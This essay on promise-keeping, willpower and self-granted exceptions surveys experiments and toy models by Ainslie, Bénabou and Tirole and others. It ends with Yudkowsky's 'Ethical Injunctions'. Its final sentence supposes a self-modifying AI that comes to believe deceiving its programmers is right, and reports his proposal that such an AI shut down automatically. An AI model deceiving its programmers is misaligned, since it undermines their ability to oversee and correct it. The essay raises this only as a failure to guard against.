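### Keeping the motive alive

A barrier that depends on a feeling is likely to weaken as the feeling fades. The demoted alcoholic taped the letter to his liquor cabinet to keep the feeling strong. Fessler and Quintelier think such devices are common, though people seldom describe them that way. A religious icon at home can renew the piety that helps someone resist temptation, and a photograph in a locket can renew devotion to the person in it.

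Other people can do the same. A support group encourages an alcoholic to recall his past failures, tells him why abstaining is worthwhile and introduces him to people who have managed it. The group may also change what he values, since people tend to imitate those they admire and adopt the views of the majority around them. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous believe that helping a newcomer also makes it easier for the mentor to stay sober.

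This differs from being among people who would punish a lapse. Fessler and Quintelier describe savings clubs whose members each pay in a fixed sum at every meeting and take turns receiving the whole pot. A member who stops paying faces the anger of those who would lose money. She may keep paying only to avoid their anger, even if she no longer cares about saving.

Some commitments become easier the longer people keep them. A man who cuts down on salt for his health eventually loses some of his taste for it. Habit can also help a little, because departing from a routine takes more concentration than following it. But Fessler and Quintelier point out that many of the commitments people care about most, such as sexual fidelity and courage in battle, don't become easier in this way. A soldier who has stood his ground once may find running away just as attractive the next time.

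Talmadge (2004), in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, suggests that recovering alcoholics can go further and acquire a volitional necessity. He thinks that someone who succeeds through Alcoholics Anonymous exchanges the grip of alcohol for a new constraint, expressed in the declaration "Today I will remain sober." Talmadge treats addiction and offers this as a clinical impression. The word "today" gives some reason to doubt it, because someone who has to renew his pledge every morning can evidently still imagine drinking by the evening. He seems to have strong resolve rather than a volitional necessity.

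### Overlooking the alternatives

A person who is less tempted needs less resolve. *Saying No to Temptation* concludes that people who pursue a goal because they want to are better at regulating themselves mainly because they face less temptation, rather than because they have more self-control. Psychologists have studied something similar in couples, who may stay faithful partly by finding other possible partners less appealing or not noticing them.

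Dennis Johnson and Caryl Rusbult reported in 1989 that people who stayed in a relationship came to think less of their alternatives over time, while those who later left came to think more of them. In another of their studies, committed and uncommitted students assessed the same possible dates for a computer dating service. Those who were more committed to their partners gave lower ratings, especially to very attractive people whom they were judging as dates for themselves. The first result could mean that people with poor alternatives tend to stay, but differences in the alternatives cannot explain the second.

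Love may also help people put alternative partners out of mind. In 2008, Gian Gonzaga and colleagues had people in relationships choose a photograph of an attractive stranger and write about that person. Each participant then wrote about love for their partner, sexual desire for their partner, or an unrelated subject, while trying not to think of the stranger. Those who wrote about love reported fewer thoughts of the stranger and later remembered less about that person's looks.

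In 2009, Jon Maner and colleagues studied an earlier stage, before people have had much chance to think. They used a word puzzle to bring romance to mind, then measured how strongly pictures of faces held people's attention. After the romantic puzzle, single people paid more attention to attractive faces of the opposite sex, but people in committed relationships paid less. Like Connie, the people in relationships did not compare their options. But Connie saw other people walking past the child and still did not consider doing so herself, whereas someone who barely notices an attractive stranger has not yet had anything to rule out. His commitment may be less secure than Connie's if the stranger sits down next to him.

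Inattention to attractive alternatives can also backfire when it is imposed from outside. Nathan DeWall and colleagues (2011) gave people in relationships a computer task that subtly drew their eyes away from attractive faces. Afterwards, these people reported less satisfaction with their relationships and less commitment to them, and viewed infidelity more favourably. In further experiments, people whose attention was restricted in this way remembered attractive alternatives better and looked at them more. DeWall and colleagues compare this to the appeal of forbidden fruit. A jealous husband who keeps his wife away from other men may therefore make them more interesting to her, whereas her own affection for him would make them less so.

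Johnson and Rusbult followed some people in relationships over time, but the other results come from modest laboratory studies, mostly with students, and the experiments on love and attention measured effects over minutes. Eli Finkel and colleagues also used a brief exercise, reporting in 2002 that people were more forgiving of a partner's betrayal after answering questions that brought their commitment to mind. When sixteen laboratories repeated the study in 2016, the questions did not even change how committed people said they felt. The replication did not test attention to alternatives, but it is a reason to be cautious about results that depend on a few minutes of writing or a word puzzle.

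### What a person can choose

In one sense, people can do what they find unthinkable because, as Zimmerman points out, they "might get themselves to find it thinkable" and then do it. Similarly, he can't speak Swahili now, but he has the power to speak it later because he could take lessons. Connie may be unable to consider ignoring the child now, but able to start steeling herself against future appeals.

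A man who can consider cheating this morning cannot make it unthinkable by tonight. He can sign an oath, spend time with different people and practise refusing small offers, but he can't choose how these steps will affect him. In Patrick and Hagtvedt's study, all the students could say "I don't eat that", but saying it helped only those who already cared about their health.

People have more control over whether they protect a barrier they already have. Someone who loves (in Frankfurt's sense) being true to her word would not try to weaken the barrier, but she could still lose it without meaning to. A doctor in a crowded emergency department may have to walk past bleeding patients every day because others need her more urgently. After some years, she may be able to walk past a bleeding child in the street, though she never chose to change in this way. If she had foreseen the change, she might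 have avoided it by choosing another job. This kind of precommitment takes less willpower than resisting a temptation, but more foresight.

### Calling the act something else

A quicker way past a barrier is to describe the forbidden act differently. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, Robert, the hospital director, outraged readers when he chose a million dollars over Johnny's liver transplant. Suppose an adviser tells him the million would pay for equipment that would save ten other children. Robert now faces a tragic choice between children, and readers thought better of him for deliberating over that kind of choice. The new description makes it respectable to weigh Johnny's life, which the taboo had prevented.

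Tetlock's 2003 review reports that many people who objected to a market in human organs became less opposed when they considered that it might be the only way to save certain lives, and that the poor could get help buying organs and protection from selling their own in desperation.

The experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues shows that a label alone can affect how often people lie. Among senders who had taken no oath, 34.2% of decisions were lies when the instructions referred to choosing a message, compared with 25.4% when they referred to lying. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that the senders with neutral instructions understood what they were doing, but took the wording to mean that it was allowed. The time these senders took supports this. Those who lied took a median of 37 seconds under oath and 31 seconds without it, and the oath should have made no difference if they hadn't realised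 that they were lying. If that is right, relabelling can work by giving people an excuse, without deceiving them.

B is open to the same kind of persuasion. Offering him 60 to break his word and cheat A would work badly, but telling him that he owes it to his children to pay for their education might work better. If he holds his family's welfare as sacred as his word, he can consider the money without feeling that he is selling his word.

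An oath that names the forbidden act leaves less room to redescribe it, which may be why the most specific oath did best in the tax experiment. But the new description is sometimes the more accurate one. Hospital budgets do save other patients, and a director who refused to hear this would let some of them die to avoid guilt. A barrier that no redescription could get past would protect B from clever talkers but also stop him from recognising a justified breach when someone pointed it out.

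### After the first lapse

Barriers can also fail all at once. In the 1980s, the psychologist Alan Marlatt and his colleague Judith Gordon described an "abstinence violation effect", in which a person who has sworn off something lapses once and then stops trying to abstain. In their account, an alcoholic who has one drink may blame a permanent weakness in himself rather than the party he was at. He feels guilty and loses confidence that he can abstain, and both make a second drink more likely.

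The example based on Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests why an identity might be especially vulnerable to a single lapse. B's confidence that his word is not for sale is worth 16 to him, so he would refuse any smaller gain. Once he has broken his word and lost that confidence, he has nothing left to protect, and even a gain of 1 would tempt him. If B instead has a conscience and feels guilt afresh each time, he loses 25 for his first breach and would lose another 25 for his second, so a lapse leaves him about as reliable as before.

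The evidence that people collapse like this is mixed. In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students a milkshake and then let them eat as much ice cream as they liked. Students who were watching their weight ate more ice cream after a milkshake, apparently because they thought the day's diet was already ruined, while the other students ate less. But when Janet Tomiyama and colleagues (2009) had dieters record what they ate in everyday life, they did not find that breaking the diet led to overeating. Saul Shiffman and colleagues (1996) followed people who had lapsed while trying to give up smoking, and found only limited support for the idea that self-blame after a first cigarette hastens a full relapse.

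There is less evidence about broken promises. In the tax experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, 5,398 people under-reported their income, but only 1,519 of them claimed to have earned nothing, so most of those who cheated did not take everything they could. Each person made only one report, so this does not show what they would have done the next time.

Therapists who follow Marlatt's approach teach patients to treat a lapse as a mistake to learn from rather than as proof that they have failed. This seems sensible for an alcoholic, who is quite likely to lapse. It is riskier for someone whose commitment depends on never considering a breach, because rehearsing what to do after a first drink requires thinking about having one.

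## Does allowing for exceptions weaken resolve?

An alcoholic who plans what to do after a first drink has allowed for an exception before it happens. People can also write exceptions into the promise itself. The maker of a conditional pledge may break it if he judges at the time that breaking it is better. This can free him from a promise that has turned out badly, but he has to decide whether the exception applies while he is tempted to break the promise.

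Suppose B gives A a conditional pledge in the trust game. If he cares only about payoffs, he will judge 30 better than 10, and he can cheat A without breaking the pledge. If "better" means morally better, the pledge is worth more, but A still depends on B's judgement. Say a good reason to break his word comes up in 5% of their dealings, and B talks himself into seeing one in 30% of the others. He then keeps his word 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5% of the time, slightly less than the two thirds that A needs, so A stays out. If B broke his word only for good reasons, he would keep it 95% of the time and A would trust him.

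In the comments on MinibearRex's LessWrong post, MixedNuts objects to adding a clause to every promise that releases the promiser if he later decides the promise was stupid, saying this would "underpower oaths". TheOtherDave replies that someone who has made a stupid promise can only act stupidly or dishonourably, and should not be surprised that both options are bad. MixedNuts answers that many people do need to know how to recover from stupid choices. Neither explains why the clause would weaken an oath, but the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory of willpower does.

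### Today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie studies what he calls personal rules, such as smoking only after meals or writing five pages a day. Nobody else enforces these rules, and the person can break them at any time. For example, some New York cab drivers seem to work each day until they have earned a fixed amount, though other researchers dispute this. On a slow day, a tired driver could go home before earning that amount.

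Ainslie's explanation is that people treat each choice as a precedent. A person's best evidence of what he will do next week is what he did in similar situations before. If he gives in today, he will expect to give in again, so more is at stake than whether he resists today. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) connects resolve with "intertemporal bargaining", a kind of negotiation between a person's present and future selves.

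To see how this could help, suppose a man divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until he gets it. He can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 100 is worth 100/2 = 50 to him today, so he takes the 60. If both rewards came ten days later, they would be worth 60/11 = 5.5 and 100/12 = 8.3, and he would plan to wait for the 100. This is the same time inconsistency that spoiled the filmgoer's plans.

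Now suppose that he will face this choice every five days, ten times in all. Today, he values the possible plans as follows:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always wait for the 100 | 97.1 |
| Always take the 60 | 90.7 |
| Take the 60 today, and wait on the other nine occasions | 107.1 |
| Take the 60 on the fourth occasion only | 95.0 |

If he believes that he will do on every occasion whatever he does today, he is choosing between 97.1 for always waiting and 90.7 for always yielding, so he waits. But yielding "just this once" is worth 107.1, so he would like to believe that today doesn't count. He doesn't have to be sure. If he thinks that after yielding today he will either wait on all nine later occasions or yield on all of them, yielding today looks better than always waiting as long as he puts the chance that he will wait above about 39%. Five days later, he can make the same argument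 about the next choice.

He would not choose to make the exception on any other day. Taking the 60 on the fourth occasion would reduce the value of his plan from 97.1 to 95.0, because he still prefers the 100 when the choice is that far off. An exception that a person wants only when the day comes is therefore suspect. An exception that he fixed in advance is much less dangerous, since waiting on every occasion but the fourth is still better than always yielding.

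The rule helps him resist larger temptations, but not every temptation. Without it, he would take anything above 50. If he expects that yielding today will lead him to yield on every later occasion, he will refuse anything up to about 66, but he will take 67. If he has an excuse that he fully believes, so that he expects to go on waiting afterwards, he will again take anything above 50.

The example also shows that such rules work badly near a known end. With only four choices left, always yielding is worth more than always waiting, even if he treats the four as a series. If he foresees this, he has less reason to keep the rule earlier. Such rules suit decisions with no obvious last occasion, such as whether to have a drink tonight.

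A rule is harder to argue with if it draws a bright line, one that a person cannot cross without noticing. "No alcohol" draws one, but "not too much" sets no clear limit, and "only on special occasions" leaves the drinker to decide what is special.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea of precedents in 2001. For each participant, they found a smaller sum that the person would take immediately rather than wait six days for a larger one, despite preferring the larger sum when both were further away. They then offered the immediate choice again, but told participants that the same offer would return in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Participants could choose differently each time, yet 33% now waited for the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best guide to how participants would choose later, 46% waited, though the sample was too small to show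 that the suggestion had helped. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% chose to wait.

The gap between 84% and the other two figures suggests how much people lose by being able to make an exception. About half of the participants apparently wanted to wait every time, but took the money immediately when they could still hope to do better later. The experiment also supports Ainslie, because just knowing that they would face the choice again changed what a third of the participants did.

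### What a lapse shows, and what an excuse hides

Ainslie's account does not explain why giving in once should change what a person does next. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) answer that people are unsure how strong their willpower is and learn about it from their own behaviour. Their later model of identity, in which B avoids asking about an offer, uses the same idea, except that B is unsure of his values rather than his willpower.

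In the model, a man decides on each of two days whether to attempt something difficult, such as not smoking. If he does, he faces a craving and must decide whether to hold out. When the craving comes, he discovers how strong his will is, but later he can't recall exactly how it felt and can only look back at what he did.

Suppose that holding out takes an effort of 6 and brings later benefits worth 20. Giving up partway brings benefits worth 8, and not trying at all brings an immediate pleasure worth 6. During the craving, the effort feels like 8 to a strong-willed man and 13 to a weak-willed one. Holding out brings 12 more in benefits than giving up, which is more than 8 but less than 13. The strong-willed man therefore holds out, while the weak-willed man gives up if he thinks only about today.

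But he also has to think about tomorrow, when the pleasure of not trying will tempt him as if it were worth 10. Trying will be worth 20 − 6 = 14 if he is strong-willed and 8 if he isn't, so he will try only if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that he is strong-willed. If he remembers giving up today, he will know that he is weak, won't try, and will get 6 when he could have had 8. Holding out today loses him only 13 − 12 = 1, so it is worth doing to avoid losing 2 tomorrow. As long as he began with enough confidence, he therefore behaves as a strong-willed man would, and his later self never finds out that he is weak.

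An excuse reduces his expected loss from giving up, even if it is untrue and might not convince him. Suppose there is a 60% chance that tomorrow he will blame the lapse on an unusually hard day and keep his confidence. His expected loss from giving up now is then only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so he gives up.

Self-confidence helps people keep rules in this model, but it has a drawback when excuses are hard to check. Bénabou and Tirole compare the man's later self to an employer hearing an employee's excuse. An employer is more willing to believe someone he already trusts, and in the same way a weak-willed man with a high opinion of himself can excuse more of his lapses. This may be why people who pride themselves on their honesty sometimes forgive themselves easily.

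People can make lapses harder to explain away. A dieter who writes down everything she eats can still eat anything, but she will find it harder to forget what she ate. Behaviour therapists have often noticed that patients who record their impulsive acts commit fewer of them. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that solemn vows work partly this way, because a memorable ceremony makes the person more likely to recall the vow later and ask whether he kept it.

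They also discuss a rule never to look for excuses. If a man follows such a rule and then remembers spending an evening looking for reasons to make an exception, he can take this as evidence that he had no good reasons. This gives him a motive not to start looking. In the envelope game, B leaves the envelope shut for a similar reason, except that he is worried about what A will think.

The model is more precise than the evidence for it. When Bénabou and Tirole wrote, no study had directly tested whether people keep rules to protect their belief in their own willpower, and they cite Kirby and Guastello's experiment as the closest. But people do seem to act in order to get good news about themselves. In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, participants held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand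 in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner, even though tolerating the cold could not have changed their hearts.

### When a rule allows too few exceptions

On some days, keeping a rule is a mistake. Someone who jogs every day should stay at home in a storm, and someone on a diet might do better to eat the dessert that a host made specially for him. To allow for such days, Bénabou and Tirole add days on which holding out is unusually costly. In their model, a strong-willed person always holds out on ordinary days and a weak-willed person always gives in on hard ones. Four patterns are then possible, depending on what they do the rest of the time:

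| Rule | Strong-willed person on a hard day | Weak-willed person on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

A rule that allows exceptions is often the best, because people hold out unless they have a good reason not to. To keep such a rule, a person must be confident enough in his willpower and able to tell afterwards whether the day really was hard. If he can never tell, the rule fails. A weak-willed person can make an excuse every day. If his later self stops accepting excuses, even a strong-willed person can't take a justified day off without looking weak to himself.

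More doubtful excuses therefore make the weak-willed man more likely to give in on ordinary days, but they can make the strong-willed man more likely to hold out on days when he shouldn't. Bénabou and Tirole use the second effect to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, whose restraint does them more harm than good. Such a person is so afraid of seeming weak to himself that he treats every decision as a test. He would be better off if he could forget his lapses altogether.

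The clinical examples go well beyond what we can learn from the model, but there is some evidence that ordinary people find their own rules too strict. In 2002, Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people to choose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a draw. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over at least as much in cash. Only 8% turned down the cash when the alternative was credit towards their grocery bills. Those who chose the luxury said they were afraid they would spend the money on something sensible like rent. They seem to have wanted an exception to their usual thrift, and to have known that they would not make one when the time came.

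A very strict rule can also make one lapse more damaging. If a rule allows no excuses, any lapse is a sign of weakness, however small the lapse or hard the day. This resembles the abstinence violation effect, in which a person who has lapsed once stops trying. A person can limit the damage by confining lapses to what Ainslie calls a "lapse district", a part of life where the person has stopped expecting self-control. A man who decides that he is hopeless about exercise, for example, may skip the gym without doubting that he can finish his work. But a lapse district can still harm other people. If a man's lapse district is lying to customers, he harms them even if he stays honest with his wife.

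Preventing lapses by force also has a drawback. A child whose parents never let him give in will behave well, but neither he nor anyone else will find out whether he could have resisted on his own. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person with moderate confidence in his willpower may therefore be less willing to test it later, and may seek more outside control.

### Backup plans

Several experiments have examined whether people try less hard after planning what to do if they fail. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, define a backup plan as a plan to achieve a different goal if the first one fails, where both goals serve the same larger purpose. For example, a doctoral student who wants an academic job might plan to apply to a company if no university hires her. Such plans are common. When Shin and Milkman questioned 120 adults at a train station, 48% had made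 one for a goal they were pursuing.

In the first experiment, 160 people at an American university unscrambled sentences, and those who did well could earn an energy bar. Before starting, half of them had to think of other ways to find free food on campus in case they failed. These people unscrambled 4.21 sentences on average, compared with 4.48 for the others.

Perhaps thinking about free food had only reminded people that it was easy to get. The next experiment tested this with 119 people online, who could earn permission to skip a five-minute task. People who had thought about other ways to save five minutes unscrambled 6.67 sentences on average. Those who had only read about easy ways to save the time unscrambled 7.18, about the same as those who had received no extra instructions (7.23). A third experiment, with 368 people, tested whether the thinking had tired them out. Those who made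 a backup plan unscrambled 6.80 sentences, while those who listed what they would do with five spare minutes unscrambled 7.12.

Shin and Milkman think that people with a backup plan want the original goal less because failure no longer seems so bad. In their last experiment, 134 people could win an extra dollar, and some of them first thought about other ways to save one. That group unscrambled an average of 2.38 sentences, compared with 3.32 for the rest. They said they had wanted the dollar less, but did not report being more distracted. How much people said they wanted the dollar statistically accounted for part of the gap in performance, though people may have said they cared less because they had done badly.

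The same effect appeared four times, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Of the six statistically significant comparisons between people with and without a backup plan, four had p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, and a strong effect would usually produce smaller ones. The tasks also took only minutes and offered trivial rewards.

Napolitano and Freund, in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, found less harm when they assigned people backup plans. They count any alternative means to the same goal, such as a speaker's written notes, as a backup plan, so their work is not a replication. In a simulated negotiation with 204 participants, people with only one line of argument chose an average of 4.66 correct statements out of seven, and those with a second in reserve chose 4.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment,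 160 people threw table tennis balls at a bucket three metres away. Those who could switch to tennis balls landed an average of 3.17 out of ten throws, and those who couldn't landed 3.49, which could also be chance. Both differences are in the direction Shin and Milkman would predict, and the samples were too small to rule out a slight effect.

Whether people used the backup plan seems to have mattered more. In the negotiation, people who switched to their second argument scored 3.93, while those who had one but never used it scored 5.10. The difference could arise only because people switch when they are doing badly. But people who thought more highly of their backup plan were more likely to switch, even after Napolitano and Freund controlled for performance in the previous round. Having a backup plan may do no harm as long as the person doesn't find it too attractive.

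Shin and Milkman expect backup plans to do harm only when success depends on effort, since wanting something less doesn't change anyone's luck. Keeping a promise may depend on both effort and luck. If B has promised to deliver goods on Friday, he can work harder to get them ready, but he can't prevent a flood. A plan for the flood should not weaken his resolve, but a plan for what to tell A if he oversleeps might.

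In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggests waiting to make a backup plan until you have done everything possible to achieve the main goal. This makes sense for a job applicant, but it would be bad advice for someone deciding when he may break a promise. Although thinking about exceptions early may reduce his motivation a little, if he waits he might already be tempted, and could then choose the exceptions that suit him.

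### Decisions that people can take back

An exception can also be a right to change one's mind. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported an experiment with students on a photography course, who each made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap the print they had kept for the other during the next few days, and others had to decide for good. The students who could swap liked their prints less. People did not expect this, and when Gilbert and Ebert let others choose between the two arrangements in advance, about two thirds wanted the chance to change their minds.

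Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they can't change. A student stuck with a photograph starts to notice its good points, while one who can still swap keeps comparing photographs. In 2011, Lottie Bullens and colleagues reported that people who had made a reversible decision kept thinking about it, which left them with less working memory for other tasks.

If promises work in the same way, a conditional pledge could weaken a person's attachment to what he promised even when nobody tempts him to break the pledge. A man who may leave a partnership whenever he judges it better has a reason to watch for other partnerships. But the students were choosing between two photographs that they liked about equally, and they owed nobody anything. Liking a photograph less is also different from abandoning a commitment, so the experiment is better evidence about satisfaction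 than about resolve.

### Slack that costs something to use

The evidence covered so far suggests that people should allow themselves as few exceptions as possible, but Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu (2017) found that some exceptions help. In one of their experiments, people could earn money by doing a short online task each day for a week. Some had a goal of doing it on all seven days and others on five. A third group had a goal of seven days but could use two "emergency" skip days if they needed them. About 53% of the people with skip days met their goal, compared with 26% of those with the five-day goal and 21% of those with the seven-day goal and no skip days.

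People with skip days needed only five days' work to succeed, the same as people with the five-day goal, so the skip days did more than make the goal easier. Sharif and Shu think that people see using up a reserve, such as a skip day, as a loss and therefore try to save it. Someone who misses Tuesday has used one of his two skips but has not failed. In 2021, the same two researchers reported that reserves also helped people carry on after a setback, though independent replications would be more convincing.

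The man with ten choices shows why the cost matters. If his rule lets him take the 60 once for free, he will want to do so today, because his plan is then worth 107.1, compared with 97.1 if he always waits. If he has to pay 11 to use the exception, the plan is worth only 96.1, so on an ordinary day he saves it. Any fee above 10 would stop him from using the exception just because he was tempted. If one day he needs money for a taxi to the hospital, he can still pay the 11 and take the 60.

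Beshears, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested a different kind of flexibility in a field experiment with 2,508 employees of a large company. For a month, some employees were paid for going to the gym only if they went within a two-hour period they had planned. Others were paid whenever they went. The people with flexible times went more often, both while the payments lasted and after they stopped. Even among groups that had exercised equally often during the month, those with fixed times cut back more afterwards.

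The experiment favours flexibility about how to keep a commitment, but it does not show that excuses for skipping it are harmless. Employees with flexible times could move a visit from the morning to the evening, but they still had to go to the gym to get paid. An employee on a fixed schedule missed his chance for the day if a meeting overran.

In a much larger experiment, also published in 2021, Milkman and colleagues compared 54 programmes designed to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. The most successful one paid members a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. With so many programmes compared, its lead was probably due partly to luck, but the result fits Sharif and Shu's view that a missed day does less damage when it does not count as giving up.

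### Which exceptions are safe?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people miss workouts and B cheats for different reasons. Someone who wants to exercise may have a meeting, a cold or a sick child, and a rule that doesn't allow for these will fail for reasons that have little to do with willpower. B's only obstacle is that he would rather have the 30. Exceptions that people grant themselves therefore deserve less trust when temptation plays a larger part in the failure.

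An exception is less likely to weaken resolve if it depends on a fact that the person can't easily bring about or wrongly convince himself of. "I will deliver on Friday unless the bridge is closed" gives B one way out, and both he and A can check whether the bridge was closed. "Unless something more important comes up" gives him a way out every week. In terms of Bénabou and Tirole's model, a closed bridge lets him make an exception without learning anything bad about himself, so he can resume his rule the following Friday. A vague excuse may leave him wondering whether he simply gave in, and if it doesn't, he probably accepts his own excuses too easily.

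Some good exceptions can't be defined so precisely. B may not be able to list in advance every emergency that would justify a late delivery, especially the most unusual ones. He can still limit how many exceptions he makes, or agree to compensate A for each one. If the compensation is more than he would gain by taking another customer's job first, he will be late only when he has a better reason. Nobody has to decide whether his reason was good. But another customer could still offer him enough to cover the compensation.

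If a person who finds it unthinkable to break his word has to ask on each occasion whether an exception applies, he is considering whether to break it, and over time he may get used to considering it. But some exceptions do not require him to search. If Connie had promised to meet a friend at noon and then saw the bleeding child, she would have run to the child without looking for a reason to be late. She could still find it unthinkable to miss an appointment for her own convenience. A man who goes through his week looking for emergencies that would excuse him from his promises keeps considering whether to break them, even if he never finds such an emergency.

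## When is it worth giving up the rare justified breach?

People who cannot consider breaking their word will sometimes keep promises they should have broken, while people who allow themselves exceptions will sometimes break promises they should have kept, even if the exceptions do not weaken their resolve. Which group does better depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

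### Counting the mistakes

Suppose B makes 1,000 promises, and it would be right to break 10 of them. If he finds it unthinkable to break his word, he keeps all 1,000, including the 10 he should break. Suppose instead that he judges case by case, and that he recognises 90% of the justified breaches but wrongly thinks a breach is justified in 5% of the other 990 cases. He then breaks 9 promises rightly and about 50 wrongly.

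B's judgement is correct about 95% of the time, but when he concludes that he ought to break a promise, he is right in only 9 cases out of 58.5, or about 15%. Doctors have the same problem when they test for a rare disease. Most people don't have the disease, so even a fairly accurate test produces more false alarms than true ones.

The exceptions may still be worthwhile if the right breaches do enough good. Let G be what a right breach gains, compared with keeping the promise, and L what a wrong one loses. Judging case by case does better than never breaking a promise only if 9G is more than 49.5L, so G must be more than 5.5 times L. B should therefore make exceptions if a right breach saves a life and a wrong one spoils somebody's dinner, but not if a right breach only saves a dinner too.

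In general, let j be the share of cases in which a breach is justified, s the share of these that B recognises, and f the share of the other cases that he wrongly judges to be justified. Allowing exceptions is worthwhile only if G/L is greater than (1 − j)f/(js). When justified breaches are rare, avoiding false alarms helps B more than recognising every justified breach. If he recognised all 10 justified breaches, the required G/L would fall only from 5.5 to 4.95, but if he halved his false alarms, it would fall to 2.75.

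### What a partner will put up with

The calculation so far depends on people accepting B's promises however often he breaks them. Suppose A gains 10 whenever B keeps a promise and loses 190 whenever he breaks one. If b is the share of promises that B breaks, A's expected gain per promise is 10(1 − b) − 190b, which is positive only if b is below 5%. B breaks 58.5 promises in 1,000, or 5.85%. A would lose an average of 1.7 per promise, so he refuses to deal with B.

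Now B loses the benefit of all the promises he would have kept, and he has no promises to break, rightly or wrongly. If he too would gain 10 from each kept promise, being unable to break his word is worth 10,000 to him over the 1,000 dealings, minus the harm he does by keeping the 10 promises he should have broken. If that harm averages more than 1,000 per promise, he would do better to make no promises of this kind.

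Changing the figures can reverse either answer:

| What B is like, or what he faces | Right breaches | Wrong breaches | G must be more than | Promises broken | Does A trust B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9 | 49.5 | 5.5 × L | 5.85% | No |
| B misjudges only 1% of ordinary cases | 9 | 9.9 | 1.1 × L | 1.89% | Yes |
| B recognises every justified breach | 10 | 49.5 | 4.95 × L | 5.95% | No |
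| Only 1 breach in 1,000 is justified | 0.9 | 49.95 | 55.5 × L | 5.09% | No |
| 100 breaches in 1,000 are justified | 90 | 45 | 0.5 × L | 13.5% | No |
| B insists on a very clear case, so he recognises 60% of justified breaches and misjudges 1% of the rest | 6 | 9.9 | 1.65 × L | 1.59% | Yes |

If B would be justified in breaking 100 of every 1,000 promises, exceptions are easily worth making. But B ought to promise less, because even with perfect judgement he would break 10% of his promises, so A won't accept them.

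If B breaks his commitment only in very clear cases, he gives up some justified breaches but keeps A's trust. Relaxing his standard to that of the original example would add 3 justified breaches and 39.6 unjustified ones, which would be worthwhile only if G were more than 13.2 times L. A strict standard may therefore be better than either allowing no exceptions or judging case by case, provided that B can stick to it when he is tempted.

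The share of broken promises A can tolerate also depends on how much he loses from each one. If he lost 100 instead of 190, he could tolerate B breaking about 9% of promises. In the trust game, where A stood to gain 10 or lose 20, he could tolerate a third. The argument from trust is strongest when one breach cancels the gains from many kept promises.

A may also not mind a justified breach. If B misses a delivery because he is taking A's injured daughter to hospital, A is unlikely to complain. Suppose that none of the 9 justified breaches harms A. He then gains 9,415 from the kept promises and loses 9,405 from the wrong breaches, a net gain of 10. These figures are too close for the example alone to show that bindings are better.

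### When B has something to gain

B is more likely to misjudge whether a breach is justified when breaking his word would make him richer. Yudkowsky builds an argument on this tendency in *Ethical Injunctions*, a 2008 essay about things people shouldn't do even if they seem right. One of his rules is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is right.

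Yudkowsky gives two reasons for such rules. The first is that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that human minds readily mistake self-interest for the greater good. If someone concludes that he should rob a bank to help others, his reasoning has probably gone wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that the robbery could be right, but he compares it to buying a lottery ticket, since some tickets win but nobody has good reason to think that his will.

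Suppose one in ten of B's promises comes with a large temptation. He wrongly sees a justified breach in 32% of the tempting cases and 2% of the others, which is still 5% overall. If justified breaches are equally common in both groups, then in every 1,000 promises he makes 0.9 right breaches and 31.7 wrong ones when tempted, so G would have to be about 35 times L to justify allowing exceptions. In the other cases he makes 8.1 right breaches and 17.8 wrong ones, so G would have to be only 2.2 times L. If he allowed himself exceptions only in those other cases, he would break 2.6% of his promises, and A would trust him.

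Yudkowsky's second reason is that some acts are "black-swan bets", which usually turn out well but occasionally end in a disaster that the person never considered. His main example is self-deception. Someone may find comfort in religion for years and then, on discovering a lump, pray instead of going to a doctor. Suppose a certain kind of lie gains 1 point 99 times out of 100 and loses 200 points the other time. Each lie loses about 1 point on average, but a person who tells 50 of them has a 60% chance of avoiding the disaster, and may decide that such lies are safe.

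Yudkowsky argues that B can't rely on a stricter threshold to correct for his errors, because whatever distorted his first calculation can distort the second. B knows that he is right only 15% of the time, so he could break his word only when G seems to be more than 5.5 times L, but a man who wants the money will also exaggerate the good he could do with it.

The strength of this answer depends on whether the second look is independent of the first. Suppose B's second look confirms 90% of his right conclusions but also 90% of his wrong ones, because he reaches both with the same motive. That leaves 8.1 right breaches and 44.6 wrong ones, and the required ratio is still 5.5. If he instead asks a friend who has nothing to gain, and who approves 90% of the right breaches but only 20% of the wrong ones, that leaves 8.1 and 9.9, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Corrupted reasoning is therefore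 a good reason not to let B decide alone, but a weaker reason to rule out exceptions altogether.

Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always want looser rules, although the complexity of modern life should sometimes call for stricter ones. There are exceptions, such as people who give up meat, but the pattern is what we would expect if people were looking for excuses. He advises people not to leave the question of whether they are wiser than their rules until they are tempted to break them. He applies the same idea to a self-modifying AI with unfinished goals, which he thinks should shut down automatically if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right.

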